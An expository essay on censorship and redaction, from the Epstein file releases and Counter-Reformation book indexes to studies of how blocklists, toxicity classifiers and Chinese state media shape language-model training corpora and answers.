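The US Justice Department made this mistake again in a far more prominent release. In November 2025 Congress passed a law requiring the department to publish its files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019. Bloomberg Government's *Epstein File Trove Includes Celebrity Photos, Redacted Files* (2025) reported that the first release, in December, consisted of thousands of heavily redacted pages. The department said it could not process everything by the deadline. According to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files*, reporters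 soon recovered some of the covered text because it was still in the files.

By April 2026 the department had published nearly 3.5 million documents, according to Connecticut Public (2026), although other news organisations describe the total in pages. Reviewers sometimes redacted too little, a failure of recall, and sometimes too much, a failure of precision. The Associated Press' *Sloppy redactions in Epstein files leave uncensored nudes in* found that one release exposed victims' identities and financial details, which the department should have protected, while a reviewer had blacked out the name of a dog. The exposures were much more harmful, and publishing a corrected file could not remove the copies that people had already downloaded.

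The department also removed files without saying so. At least 16 files disappeared from its website within a day of being posted, according to Sisak and Caruso (2025) in *At least 16 Epstein files have disappeared from the DOJ's site*. People noticed quickly because so many were reading and copying the release. *Justice Department publishes missing Epstein files involving uncorroborated claim about Trump* (Durkin Richer, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the department published other files it said it had withheld by mistake.

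Judging whether the remaining redactions were excessive requires the full text, which members of Congress got access to in February. ABC News' *Lawmakers who reviewed unredacted Epstein files blast DOJ over blacked-out names* (2026) reported that both Republicans and Democrats thought the department had wrongly hidden some passages. Historians usually wait decades to compare redacted documents with the full text. Partisanship is unlikely to explain the complaint, since members of both parties made it, but the lawmakers saw selected files, so we can't infer an error rate for the whole release from their judgment.

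CBS News' *What's missing from the Epstein files?* identified unexplained redactions, missing documents and gaps in e-mail records, although the Justice Department said it had released everything the law required. In June a judge ordered the department to unredact several files or explain why it could not (CBS News, *Judge orders DOJ to either unredact more Epstein files or explain why*). The department replied that its redactions were appropriate (ABC News, *DOJ declines to turn over additional Epstein files, says redactions were appropriate*, 2026). By the end of July a judge was reviewing the redactions (Scripps News, *Judge reviewing whether DOJ over-redacted Epstein documents*, 2026). In November the Republican-led House Oversight Committee criticised the administration's handling of the release (Associated Press, *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release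 of Epstein records*, 2026).

Another mass review, at the Pentagon, seems to have gone wrong because it relied on words out of context. In early 2025 the Trump administration ordered the armed forces to remove online material that promoted diversity programmes. In March reporters obtained a list of more than 26,000 images that the services had marked for removal. It included photographs of the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima and that the pilot had named after his mother, apparently because of the word "gay". The list also included a picture of a dredging project, apparently because an engineer in it had the surname Gay.

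The selection must have relied on captions or file names, with little or no human checking before the list reached the press, because nobody who looked at a picture of a bomber would have mistaken it for diversity material. An entry on the list didn't prove that anyone had deleted the image, and the aircraft is so famous that its photographs survive in many other collections. Developers who filter training data with word blocklists risk the same error on a larger scale, and outsiders are less likely to see a list of what was flagged.

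### Silence as a signal

Redaction can draw attention to words that nobody would otherwise have noticed. In 2011 the US government prepared to release the complete Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that newspapers had published in part in 1971. One agency wanted to hide eleven words, although they had already appeared in print. Archivists warned that the historian John Prados would quickly find the earlier version and publicise it, according to an account from FAS. The government dropped the redaction and named neither the agency nor the words. A black bar would have shown readers where the words were, and without one they were very hard to find in some 7,000 pages.

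The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov made a famous inference from missing text. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger, and they published a short report in an American journal. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, Flerov visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response and almost nothing on nuclear fission. The leading American researchers had stopped publishing on it. Flerov concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to start its own project.

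Flerov was right that fission research had become secret. American physicists had begun voluntarily withholding papers on fission in 1940, before the government had a large bomb project. This hid their results, but it also left a noticeable silence in a busy field. Flerov could recognize it because he knew who should have been publishing and on what. A reader without his training would hardly have noticed, because the journals were still full of other physics.

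The silence had other possible causes, however. Many physicists had left their laboratories for different war work. Edwin McMillan, who helped discover the first element heavier than uranium in 1940, went to work on radar later that year. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why this matters. The odds that a secret project exists should rise by a factor of

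P(silence if there is a project) / P(silence if there is none).

Silence is much stronger evidence of a secret project when it is selective, as some invented figures illustrate. If a secret project had a 90% chance of silencing the journals and war work alone had a 30% chance, the silence would be three times as likely with a secret project. That would raise the probability of one from 50% to 75%. If the same physicists had kept publishing about everything except fission, war work would have been a much poorer explanation. If war work had only a 5% chance of producing that pattern and a secret project still had a 90% chance, the ratio would be 18 and the probability would rise from 50% to about 95%.

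Flerov had been pressing colleagues to resume fission research since late 1941 for other reasons, so the missing papers strengthened a belief he already held. Their absence suggested that the Americans took a bomb seriously, but not how far they had got or which methods they had chosen.

The silence explains much of Flerov's conclusion but much less of what the Soviet government did, because the government had a better source. In the autumn of 1941, months before Flerov's letter, spies in London had sent Moscow the conclusions of a secret British committee that thought a uranium bomb feasible. In September 1942 the government ordered uranium research to resume, and the project's scientists later relied heavily on stolen documents. Flerov's letter may have helped to persuade officials who distrusted their spies, but the Soviet Union would probably have learned of the American project without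 him.

In the *Progressive* case of 1979, officials objected to a magazine article and so gave outsiders information that they could have withheld by staying silent. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, wrote the article, on the principle of the hydrogen bomb, for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. He wanted to show that secrecy about nuclear weapons kept citizens out of a debate while protecting little. He worked from published material, tours of weapons factories and interviews with people who knew the subject.

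The Department of Energy learned of the draft and demanded cuts, and when the magazine refused, the government went to court. In March a federal judge blocked publication. The government argued that some of the article's ideas had never appeared together in public, even if individual pieces had. Document reviewers use a similar argument, known as the mosaic theory, to withhold items that are harmless on their own but might reveal a secret in combination. Richelson and colleagues found that reviewers had applied it broadly, removing more than 100 items marked unclassified from one 1999 military directive. Researchers now test whether language models can combine scattered facts in the same way.

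Morland put his account together before the government objected, so he relied mostly on his sources and persistence, and little on official silence. But nobody outside the weapons programme could have been sure that a journalist with his background had got it right. The lawsuit greatly reduced that doubt. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the wartime bomb project, supported the government with a sworn statement that the article contained ideas missing from the public literature. An expert in another country could have learned more about the article's accuracy from that statement than from Morland's reputation.

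Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected documents on nuclear weapons, proposed a hydrogen bomb design contest based on this effect. The winner would be the first person whose entry the Department of Energy classified. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison published a long letter by Hansen on the same subject as Morland's article, and the government abandoned its case. *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November. The article came close to the secret, as the government had said, but it contained a mistake, and the magazine printed Morland's correction in December.

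## Statistical studies of what censorship achieved

The best-known stories about censorship tend to be about failures, because a successful removal, such as the quiet seizure of a book with few readers, leaves little to report. *Inhibition of Publication and Its Results*, a short 1877 journal note, reported that sales of an English book had risen from 500 copies before a prosecution to 125,000 since. The date and figures fit *Fruits of Philosophy*, a birth-control pamphlet for which Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant stood trial that year.

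Stories about censorship backfiring can make it seem more common than it is. If officials suppressed 1,000 books, and ten became bestsellers as a result while the other 990 disappeared, the true share of backfires would be 1%. But if historians heard about all ten bestsellers and only ten of the lost books, half of the cases they knew would be backfires. Economists and political scientists try to avoid this bias by measuring whole groups of authors or readers, including people nobody wrote stories about.

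### The dispute over Spain

Historians argued about the overall effect of the Index long before anyone had such data. Henry Charles Lea, an American historian, blamed it in 1906 for "arresting the development of the Spanish intellect". Henry Kamen, a later historian of the Spanish Inquisition, thought practical obstacles had always kept the Inquisition's censorship from being very effective. He considered the 1559 index the only repressive one before the eighteenth century. According to the University of Notre Dame, few historians still accept Lea's claim. Other historians, however, have found that the censors were more effective in some periods than in others and affected some kinds of writing much more.

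The history of *La Celestina*, a bawdy Spanish classic about a procuress, supports Kamen. The Inquisition didn't expurgate it until 1640, after more than thirty editions, and didn't ban it until 1790. But the survival of one popular book doesn't show what other authors decided not to write. The historian Ángel Alcalá argued that the Inquisition subjected book lovers and open-minded people to a suspicion that pervaded Spanish life. Most Spaniards never saw a copy of the index, but they regularly saw notices of banned books on church walls. Writers could have felt that suspicion even if inspectors missed most of the forbidden books. Kamen's evidence is mainly about enforcement, so it doesn't directly test Lea's claim about what Spaniards thought and wrote.

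### Italian scholars

Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, tried to measure how censorship affected what scholars wrote. They listed about 2,900 published scholars who belonged to Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, and checked which had works on the Index. They counted each scholar's publications, including later editions, in WorldCat, a combined catalogue of thousands of libraries. The table gives the median number of publications per scholar, with figures for other countries from a related database.

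| Period | Italy | Spain and Portugal | Great Britain and Ireland | All Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–1469 | 72 | 32 | 15 | 27 |
| 1470–1539 | 93 | 47 | 77 | 53 |
| 1540–1609 | 73 | 33 | 146 | 61 |
| 1610–1679 | 40 | 15 | 210 | 59 |
| 1680–1749 | 27 | 6 | 137 | 51 |

Italy declined after the first indexes appeared, and Spain and Portugal declined more steeply. The Spanish and Portuguese figures seem to fit Lea's account better than Kamen's, but they can't settle the dispute, because Spain also had wars and a long economic crisis in the seventeenth century.

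In each period, only 5% to 11% of the Italian scholars had a work on the Index, but they were among the most widely published. The median for censored scholars of 1470–1539 was about 1,200 publications, against 93 for all scholars (converted from logarithms). By 1680–1749 it was about 170, against 27. Blasutto and de la Croix think the gap narrowed because talented people moved to safer subjects, as the capable Roman mathematician Michelangelo Ricci did when he gave up mathematics for church law. They accept that a change in Church policy could also have narrowed the gap.

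To estimate what Italian scholars would have published without the Index, they built a model in which knowledge passes from one generation to the next through books. Some books comply with Church teaching and others are "revolutionary". Each generation reads both kinds, keeps the best idea it finds in each and adds to it, and printers then choose which kind to print. Without censorship, the average usefulness *k* of revolutionary knowledge changes from generation *t* to the next according to

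*k*ₜ₊₁ = (1 + *ν*) *k*ₜ *m*ₜ *μ*ₜ₊₁

where *m* is the share of printers producing revolutionary books, *μ* is the number of books a person can buy in a lifetime, and *ν* measures the contribution of new ideas. Censorship leaves the next generation with fewer revolutionary books to learn from. It therefore writes weaker ones, more printers switch to safe books, and the loss grows with each generation. In the fitted model the Church removes only 18% of revolutionary books, yet the share of revolutionary authors falls from 52% to 29% by the last period. Without censorship it would have risen to 62%.

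Their main result is that the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher in 1680–1749 without censorship. Because this is a percentage of a logarithm, the increase in publications themselves is much larger. The average logarithm would have risen from 3.4 to 4.88, which takes a typical scholar from about 30 publications to about 130. About half of the effect comes from people moving to safer work and half from the missing books. Italy's falling income had only about a quarter as much effect as censorship.

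Other versions of the model gave figures from 27% to 59%. In a 2022 draft, Blasutto and de la Croix estimated a 34% reduction, which means the level would have been about 52% higher without censorship. The size of the effect is therefore much less certain than its direction.

The main weakness of the 43% figure is that it comes from switching off censorship inside the model, since there was no uncensored Italy for comparison. When Blasutto and de la Croix ran the model for Britain, with no censorship and a lower starting point, the results were fairly close to the real British figures. This gives the model some support, but Britain also had growing Atlantic trade and many other advantages. The publication counts include modern reprints, so they partly measure later fame.

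Other economists have relied less on a model and more on comparisons between cities or firms. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, digitised data on the books that the Church censored during the Counter-Reformation. In one test, they relate the number of indexed books printed in a city to the number of famous people who were born or moved there. They concluded that the Church achieved its main aim of quelling dissent, but that this meant "losing creative minds". Their estimates also suggest that Roman censorship reached more of Italy than historians had thought. However, cities that printed many condemned books were probably unusual to begin with, and some may have declined for other reasons.

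Comino, Galasso and Graziano, in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, compared Venetian printers who had specialised in books the Church considered transgressive with Venetian printers who had not. Venice had very little censorship until 1547, when a shift in the European balance of power brought the republic closer to the pope. Both groups worked in the same local economy, so a plague or a trade slump is less likely to explain any difference between them. Like Becker and colleagues, they found that censorship reduced publishing and had long-lasting effects. But printers of safe books may have picked up business that the others lost, in which case the comparison would overstate Venice's overall loss.

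This research favours Lea's view that censorship did lasting damage, at least in Italy. Kamen could also be right that enforcement was patchy, because in Blasutto and de la Croix's model a censor who misses four-fifths of the forbidden books can still do great harm over several generations.

### Free access for students in Beijing

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, used an experiment in China to test what people would read if they were free to choose, which records from early modern Italy can't show. A system known as the Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites in China, but people can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their internet traffic through a computer abroad.

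In late 2015 Chen and Yang recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities and gave a random group free access for 18 months to a fast tool for bypassing the firewall. Software recorded which foreign sites they visited. Among students who received the tool and nothing else, only 55% activated it. Overlooked messages don't explain the low rate, since 86% of the students who won a free video-streaming account through the same channels activated it within a week. Among those who actively used the tool, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news.

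A random subgroup also received encouragement, starting with two months of newsletters about foreign news sites, which had little effect. Four quizzes followed, which paid $2.50 for a correct answer that students could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Among students who had activated the tool, average reading time on the site rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. The average for American subscribers was 12.9 minutes, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* About 23% of the encouraged students later paid to keep their access.

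Fear of the government was probably not the main obstacle, since $2.50 is unlikely to have overcome it. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated the value of uncensored news. Reading it changed their opinions considerably. SCCEI reports that their trust in the Chinese government was 21.3% lower than that of students without access. But the news did not spread far. When a student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, their roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly.

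The students were elite, and about a quarter dropped out before the final survey, at similar rates across the groups. Chen and Yang also excluded 331 students who already used such tools from the random assignment. The experiment therefore measured demand only among students who had not sought access before, and understates demand among students as a whole.

### The Instagram block

Chen and Yang cite a study by the political scientists Hobbs and Roberts in which censorship pushed people to evade it. On 29 September 2014, the Chinese government suddenly blocked the photo-sharing service Instagram during protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts collected Instagram posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. The number of users posting each day in their sample fell from about 6,400 to about 3,400. The 53% who kept posting must have been using a VPN. One VPN app went from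 the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth overnight.

People who installed a VPN to keep looking at photographs could also reach sites that the government had blocked for years. The rate of new Twitter sign-ups from mainland China rose by more than 600% on the day of the block. These new users mostly followed entertainers and athletes, but some soon began to mention Hong Kong politics. Blocked Chinese Wikipedia pages, including some on the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, received about 160,000 more views than in the preceding week.

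Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It differs from the better-known Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes more people want to see it. Instagram lost users, but the people who stayed gained access to political material they had not been looking for.

The protests are a less likely explanation, because Twitter sign-ups did not jump when the protests began on 26 September, or in Hong Kong at any point that week. But people who tag their location are not typical users, and the Wikipedia figures include readers outside China. The government also made VPNs harder to use over the following months. Even so, when the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, the people discussing his death on Twitter included about three times as many who had joined in the week after the block as earlier sign-up rates would have predicted.

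### Book bans in American libraries

The free-speech group PEN America counted 10,046 book bans in US public schools in the 2023–24 school year in *Banned in the USA*, counting a title once for each district that removed it. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) used library records from 38 states between January 2021 and June 2022 to study how such bans affected borrowing. It compared the change in loans of the 25 most frequently banned titles after each title's first ban with the change for 349 books that had been about equally popular.

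Loans of the banned titles rose by 12% relative to the comparison books, and by 11.2% in states without bans. Books by lesser-known authors accounted for the whole increase, and loans rose more for titles that got more attention on Twitter. Records from Seattle suggest that children were among the new readers. The comparison books dealt with other subjects, so growing interest in books about race and gender could explain part of the rise, though the researchers also tried several other comparison groups.

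Goncalves, Langrock and colleagues (2024), in *Book bans in political context*, found instead that bans had little effect on state or national interest in the books, as measured by Google searches and sales, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's account of their research, *Most U.S. Book Bans Target Children’s Literature Featuring Diverse Characters*.

The two results are easier to reconcile because the 12% rise covers only 25 books. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues identified 468 banned titles and chose 25 that had been in the news. About 80% of the 468 appeared only in mass bans of eight or more books, where each title got little attention. If loans of the 25 rose by 12% and loans of the rest did not change, the average rise across all 468 would be about 0.6%, which would be very hard to detect.

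Even for the famous 25, statewide totals could hide a loss of readers at the school that removed the book. A pupil with no other library nearby may go without it while people elsewhere borrow it more. The records also end in mid-2022, and the increase may have shrunk since then as bans became routine, because news organisations can't give much coverage to each of 10,000 bans a year.

### When removal works on readers

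Readers who know about a cut will look for the missing content only if they think it is worth the trouble. Chen and Yang removed almost all of the trouble for students, but most still saw no reason to look. The Instagram block made access harder for people who already knew exactly what they were missing. People learned from the American bans about books they had never heard of, and most of these people could still borrow the books easily.

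Small obstacles therefore keep most people away, so a censor doesn't have to make information impossible to get. The Open Technology Fund describes how the Chinese government slows down websites and hides search results, which has large effects even though determined users can get past it. Lifting a block may not undo those effects by itself. As Yang told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look."

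Hobbs and Roberts expect a block to backfire when it is sudden, when people have no good substitute and when evasion carries little risk of punishment. The Chinese government avoided a sudden block of Google by slowing the service down for years before blocking it completely in 2014, which gave users time to move gradually to Chinese alternatives.

Much of this could apply to people who use AI systems. A refusal, like a visible cut, alerts users that something is missing, and those who care can try another model. An answer that leaves out the sensitive part without saying so doesn't alert them, and most would probably accept it, as the Beijing students accepted the news they already had. But while a government can count censorship as a success if 95% of people never look, a developer trying to keep weapons instructions from a few determined users can't, because those users are the least likely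 to give up over a small obstacle.

The findings about readers don't apply to model training. Human readers miss a page that loads slowly or is buried in search results, but training software processes every document in the corpus. Making a text harder to find therefore doesn't keep it out of a model if the text is still in the corpus. A model with a web search tool is more like a human reader, except that an extra search takes it very little effort. The findings about authors apply to models more directly, because no model can learn from a book that a scholar was too afraid to write.

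## Training corpora already shaped by blocklists and state censorship

Developers collect most of their training text from the web, where governments and publishers have already removed or altered some material, and then filter out more. Auditors have looked for evidence of both the earlier changes and the developers' filtering in the corpora that developers publish.

### The C4 blocklist

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a collection of English web pages that Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot and used to train a model called T5. One of their filters dropped any page that contained even one word from a blocklist, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed, where wrongly blocking a suggestion had almost no consequence.

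*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed about 8% of the pages, reducing them from 395 million to 365 million, but 21% of the text, reducing it from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word, whatever its subject.

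The researchers sorted a random sample of 100,000 dropped pages into 50 groups by content. Only 16 of the groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. More than 31% of the dropped pages may have been ones the list was meant to catch, since it also targeted hateful and otherwise offensive text. But "sex" was one of the listed words, so the filter would drop a medical page that used it, just as the *Enola Gay* apparently ended up on the Pentagon's list of images because of the word "Gay".

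Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were much more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned racial or ethnic groups. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages containing "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or relationships. Most of the sample was therefore the kind of text the filter was meant to remove.

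To see whose writing the blocklist removed, Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a program trained on 60 million tweets and US census data for the places the tweets came from. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. The program classifies pages by their wording and can't identify an author's race, and it may be less reliable on web pages than on tweets.

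Even so, the blocklist accounts for little of the shortage of African American English in C4. About 256,000 pages, or only 0.07% of the final corpus, were in that dialect. If the filter removed 42% of such pages, there were about 440,000 before, still only 0.11% of the corpus. The rest of the shortage must come from the web itself, the other filters or the program's failure to recognise the dialect in more formal writing.

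Dodge and colleagues advised developers not to use blocklists and predicted that models trained on the filtered text would perform poorly on writing by and about minorities. The prediction is plausible, but they did not test it by training models on the filtered and unfiltered versions of the corpus.

### From words to websites

Developers of several later corpora blocked websites instead of words. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes OSCAR, whose developers used the UT1 blocklist, a list of web addresses usually used by schools to restrict what pupils can open. The list's adult section had about 3.7 million entries. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, combined with a score for suspicious words in the web address. Arnett, Jones and colleagues report in *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) that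 the developers of FineWeb, a large public corpus, and of Meta's Llama 3 model also blocked listed addresses, while Dolma's developers used classifiers to filter their corpus for hate speech and sexual content.

These descriptions go up to 2024 and cover corpora whose developers published their methods. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These companies had not published the models' training data, so outsiders could not audit the filters applied to that data as Dodge and colleagues had audited C4's.

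A filter that blocks sites by address doesn't remove a medical page just for containing the word "sex", but it removes every page of a listed site. The adult section of the UT1 blocklist includes several social networks because their users can post adult material, so a filter based on it also removes those users' ordinary conversations. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) extended UT1 by blocking sites on which more than a tiny share of pages named a dating site or used a forbidden expression. The paper deliberately favoured recall over precision and acknowledged that its list included many harmless websites.

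### Old documents and toxicity scores

Classifiers can take context into account, but they do so badly on text unlike their training examples. Arnett and colleagues worked with Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain text mostly from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century books and periodicals. They tried a toxicity classifier that was trained on modern web text and scores each passage from 0 to 1.

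The classifier gave a score of 0.99 to a Bible passage about which meat the Israelites could eat and how they should pay their tithes. It gave 0.97 to the inscription on a French church bell from 1753, which recorded who had donated the bell. Arnett and colleagues suspect that archaic English caused the first error, and that capital letters, scanning mistakes and French contributed to the second. Another high-scoring text combined advice on managing railway workers, which included the words "fear, hate and strike", with an advertisement for baking powder and a report on the census.

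A blocklist would do no better on such material. For example, in one set of old newspapers, "bitch" always meant a female dog or other animal. Arnett and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the problem and did not measure an error rate, so the examples show that the classifier can be badly wrong about old text but not how often. Mistakes also matter more for historical text than for web text, because there is much less digitised historical text to replace what a filter removes.

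The researchers therefore built their own classifier, Celadon. They had Llama 3.1 rate two million passages for violence and four kinds of discrimination, each on a scale from 0 to 3, and trained Celadon on about 640,000 of the rated passages. Celadon's weighted accuracy, which adjusts for the rarity of high scores, was between 70% and 75%. However, this figure measures agreement with Llama, whose ratings the researchers had checked against only 15 human-annotated passages.

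Passages with low total scores stay unchanged. Llama writes a content warning for those in the middle range, leaving the original words in place, and rewrites the worst passages to remove the offensive content while keeping the style and tone. This substitution carries the same risk as Salviati's *Decameron*. When a passage contained only a hateful belief, Llama rewrote all of it to oppose that belief. A model trained on the result could learn that a nineteenth-century newspaper had argued for tolerance when it had argued against it. The researchers did ask Llama to list its changes, which Salviati never did for his readers.

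### Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia

A government can change what a model learns by controlling what people publish, without editing the training corpus. Yang and Roberts (2021) tested this in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* with two Chinese reference works. The Chinese government has completely blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia since May 2015. Baidu Baike, which people in mainland China use instead, had 16 million entries by 2019, about 16 times as many as Chinese-language Wikipedia. Its editors must register under their real names, and reviewers check every edit before it appears. Pages on sensitive subjects may cite only government media. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on Wu'erkaixi, a leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests, the site returned an error.

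They compared word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent how people use each word. Other researchers had already trained one set on each encyclopedia with Word2Vec, a program that assigns every word 300 numbers and adjusts them so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Each list can be drawn as an arrow, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows is closer to 1 the more nearly they point the same way.

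Yang and Roberts first chose the words to test. For each political idea, such as elections, three native speakers agreed on one typical word. The researchers then took the 50 words nearest to it in each set of embeddings and kept only synonyms or examples of the idea. For dissidents and historical events, they used names.

They then chose two sets of words for comparison. The first came from themes in Chinese propaganda, with stability and prosperity as positive words and chaos and decline as negative ones. The second came from a general dictionary of approving and disapproving words. For each tested word *t* they calculated

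*s*(*t*) = average cosine with the positive words − average cosine with the negative words.

In an example with invented figures, if "democracy" had an average cosine of 0.30 with the positive words and 0.20 with the negative ones in one encyclopedia, its score would be the difference, 0.10. If the averages in the other encyclopedia were 0.22 and 0.27, its score there would be −0.05, indicating a less favourable meaning.

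The two sets of embeddings don't share an origin or scale, so the researchers standardised both before calculating angles. They also dropped six tested words that were missing from one of the two vocabularies, so a name censored so heavily that it never appears in Baidu Baike can't affect the result.

Finally, Yang and Roberts subtracted the average score in Wikipedia from the average in Baidu Baike and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the scores. The table gives some of the results. A negative number means Baidu Baike was less favourable. Effects of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are conventionally considered small, medium and large. Brackets mark results that did not significantly support what Yang and Roberts had predicted.

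| Subject | Propaganda words | General words |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | (0.06) |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action, such as protests | −0.66 | (−0.09) |
| People the Communist Party denounces | −0.91 | (0.50) |
| Surveillance | (0.09) | 0.73 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |

The results for democracy and the Party hold on both sets of words. The result for denounced people changes direction, and Yang and Roberts think this is because Baidu Baike contains so little about them. Of the 18 people they tested, 12 had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, though Wikipedia is much smaller. If Yang and Roberts are right, deleting text and rewriting it had different effects. Baidu Baike's many approved articles about the Party gave the Party's name a favourable meaning, but it had so few articles about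 dissidents that their names were left without a clear meaning.

Yang and Roberts also tested whether these differences mattered in practice. They labelled about 5,000 ordinary news headlines as positive, negative or neutral and trained pairs of classifiers on them. The classifiers in each pair differed only in which encyclopedia their word embeddings came from. Yang and Roberts then tested them on more than 12,000 headlines containing the political words.

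Overall accuracy was almost identical, at 82.8% with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia for the best design, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have seen that the classifiers made different mistakes. Those based on Baidu Baike tended to rate headlines about freedom, democracy and protest more negatively. One gave a negative rating to a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does, while its Wikipedia counterpart matched the human label of positive. Wikipedia's associations also caused errors, such as a positive rating for a critical headline about "cancel culture" and freedom.

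The experiment shows that the choice of encyclopedia changed the classifiers' judgements, because nothing else differed. It can't show how much of the change came from censorship. Scholars can compare Salviati's altered *Decameron* with the original, but no uncensored Baidu Baike exists for comparison. Wikipedia is an imperfect substitute because it is a separate work by different people, and because an earlier block in 2005 led even people outside mainland China to contribute less to it.

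### State media in web corpora

Ahmed and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a web archive used to train language models, for 326 websites known to follow Chinese information controls, including government sites and state media. They found text from 325 of them. This confirms that the archive contains such text but doesn't measure how much, because a site with one page counts the same as a site with a million.

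Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, measured how much Chinese state media text appears in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus made from Common Crawl. They collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the government had scripted or that had appeared on an official propaganda app, then searched the corpus for long stretches of the same wording. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

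Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were copies elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked official websites would miss most of the scripted text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure, 0.2% of the Chinese text in FineWeb's multilingual edition, partly because it counted only pages on state media outlets' own sites.

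Li and colleagues also traced changes in FineWeb's English pages from state media, a category that includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as government-controlled outlets. The controlled outlets' share of these pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The researchers applied 2025 labels to every year, but the share also rose with 2022 labels, from 33% to 82%.

State media remained a small part of the English corpus, falling from 0.36% of pages to 0.19%. Multiplying the two sets of figures shows that controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of all pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change in 2024 to publishers who asked web crawlers to stay away, which independent broadcasters did much more often. Those broadcasters withdrew their own pages rather than being censored, while the controlled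 outlets mostly left theirs in place.

State media make up a larger share of pages in languages with little other text online. They supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. In both languages, more than half of the state media pages came from outlets labelled as controlled. That label now also covers the US government's Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, so the Uyghur figure does not measure Chinese control alone. State media also supplied 6.8% of the Māori pages, all from independent public broadcasters.

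Some developers have begun to filter training data for state influence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed Russian text on certain topics, arguing that Russian law had already suppressed other opinions and left mainly the state's. They also cite a network of pro-Russian websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data. Such a filter can reduce the state's share of the remaining text, but if it removes most of the Russian text on a topic, the model will have to rely on text in other languages.

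### From the corpus to the answers

Finding state-approved text in a corpus doesn't prove that it changes a model's answers. Ahmed and colleagues looked for an effect by asking seven Western models the same questions in Simplified characters, used mostly in mainland China, and in Traditional characters, used mostly in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The wording and grammar stayed the same, so translation could not explain a difference in the answers. The study left out Chinese-built chatbots, which often withhold political answers under government rules, as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes.

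When asked in Simplified Chinese characters about the Uyghurs, a Muslim people in western China, ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. When asked in Traditional characters, it instead described mass detention and accused the government of genocide.

The overall results were less consistent. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and two Gemini models gave answers in Simplified characters that more often resembled censored text, according to a classifier trained to tell Baidu Baike from Wikipedia. Two Claude models did the opposite. Llama's answers also differed on 491 neutral nouns, for which censorship should make no difference. On a second measure, how opinionated the answers were, GPT-4o and one Gemini model differed on the neutral nouns as well as the sensitive subjects. No model showed the expected difference on both measures without also differing on the nouns in at least one of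 them.

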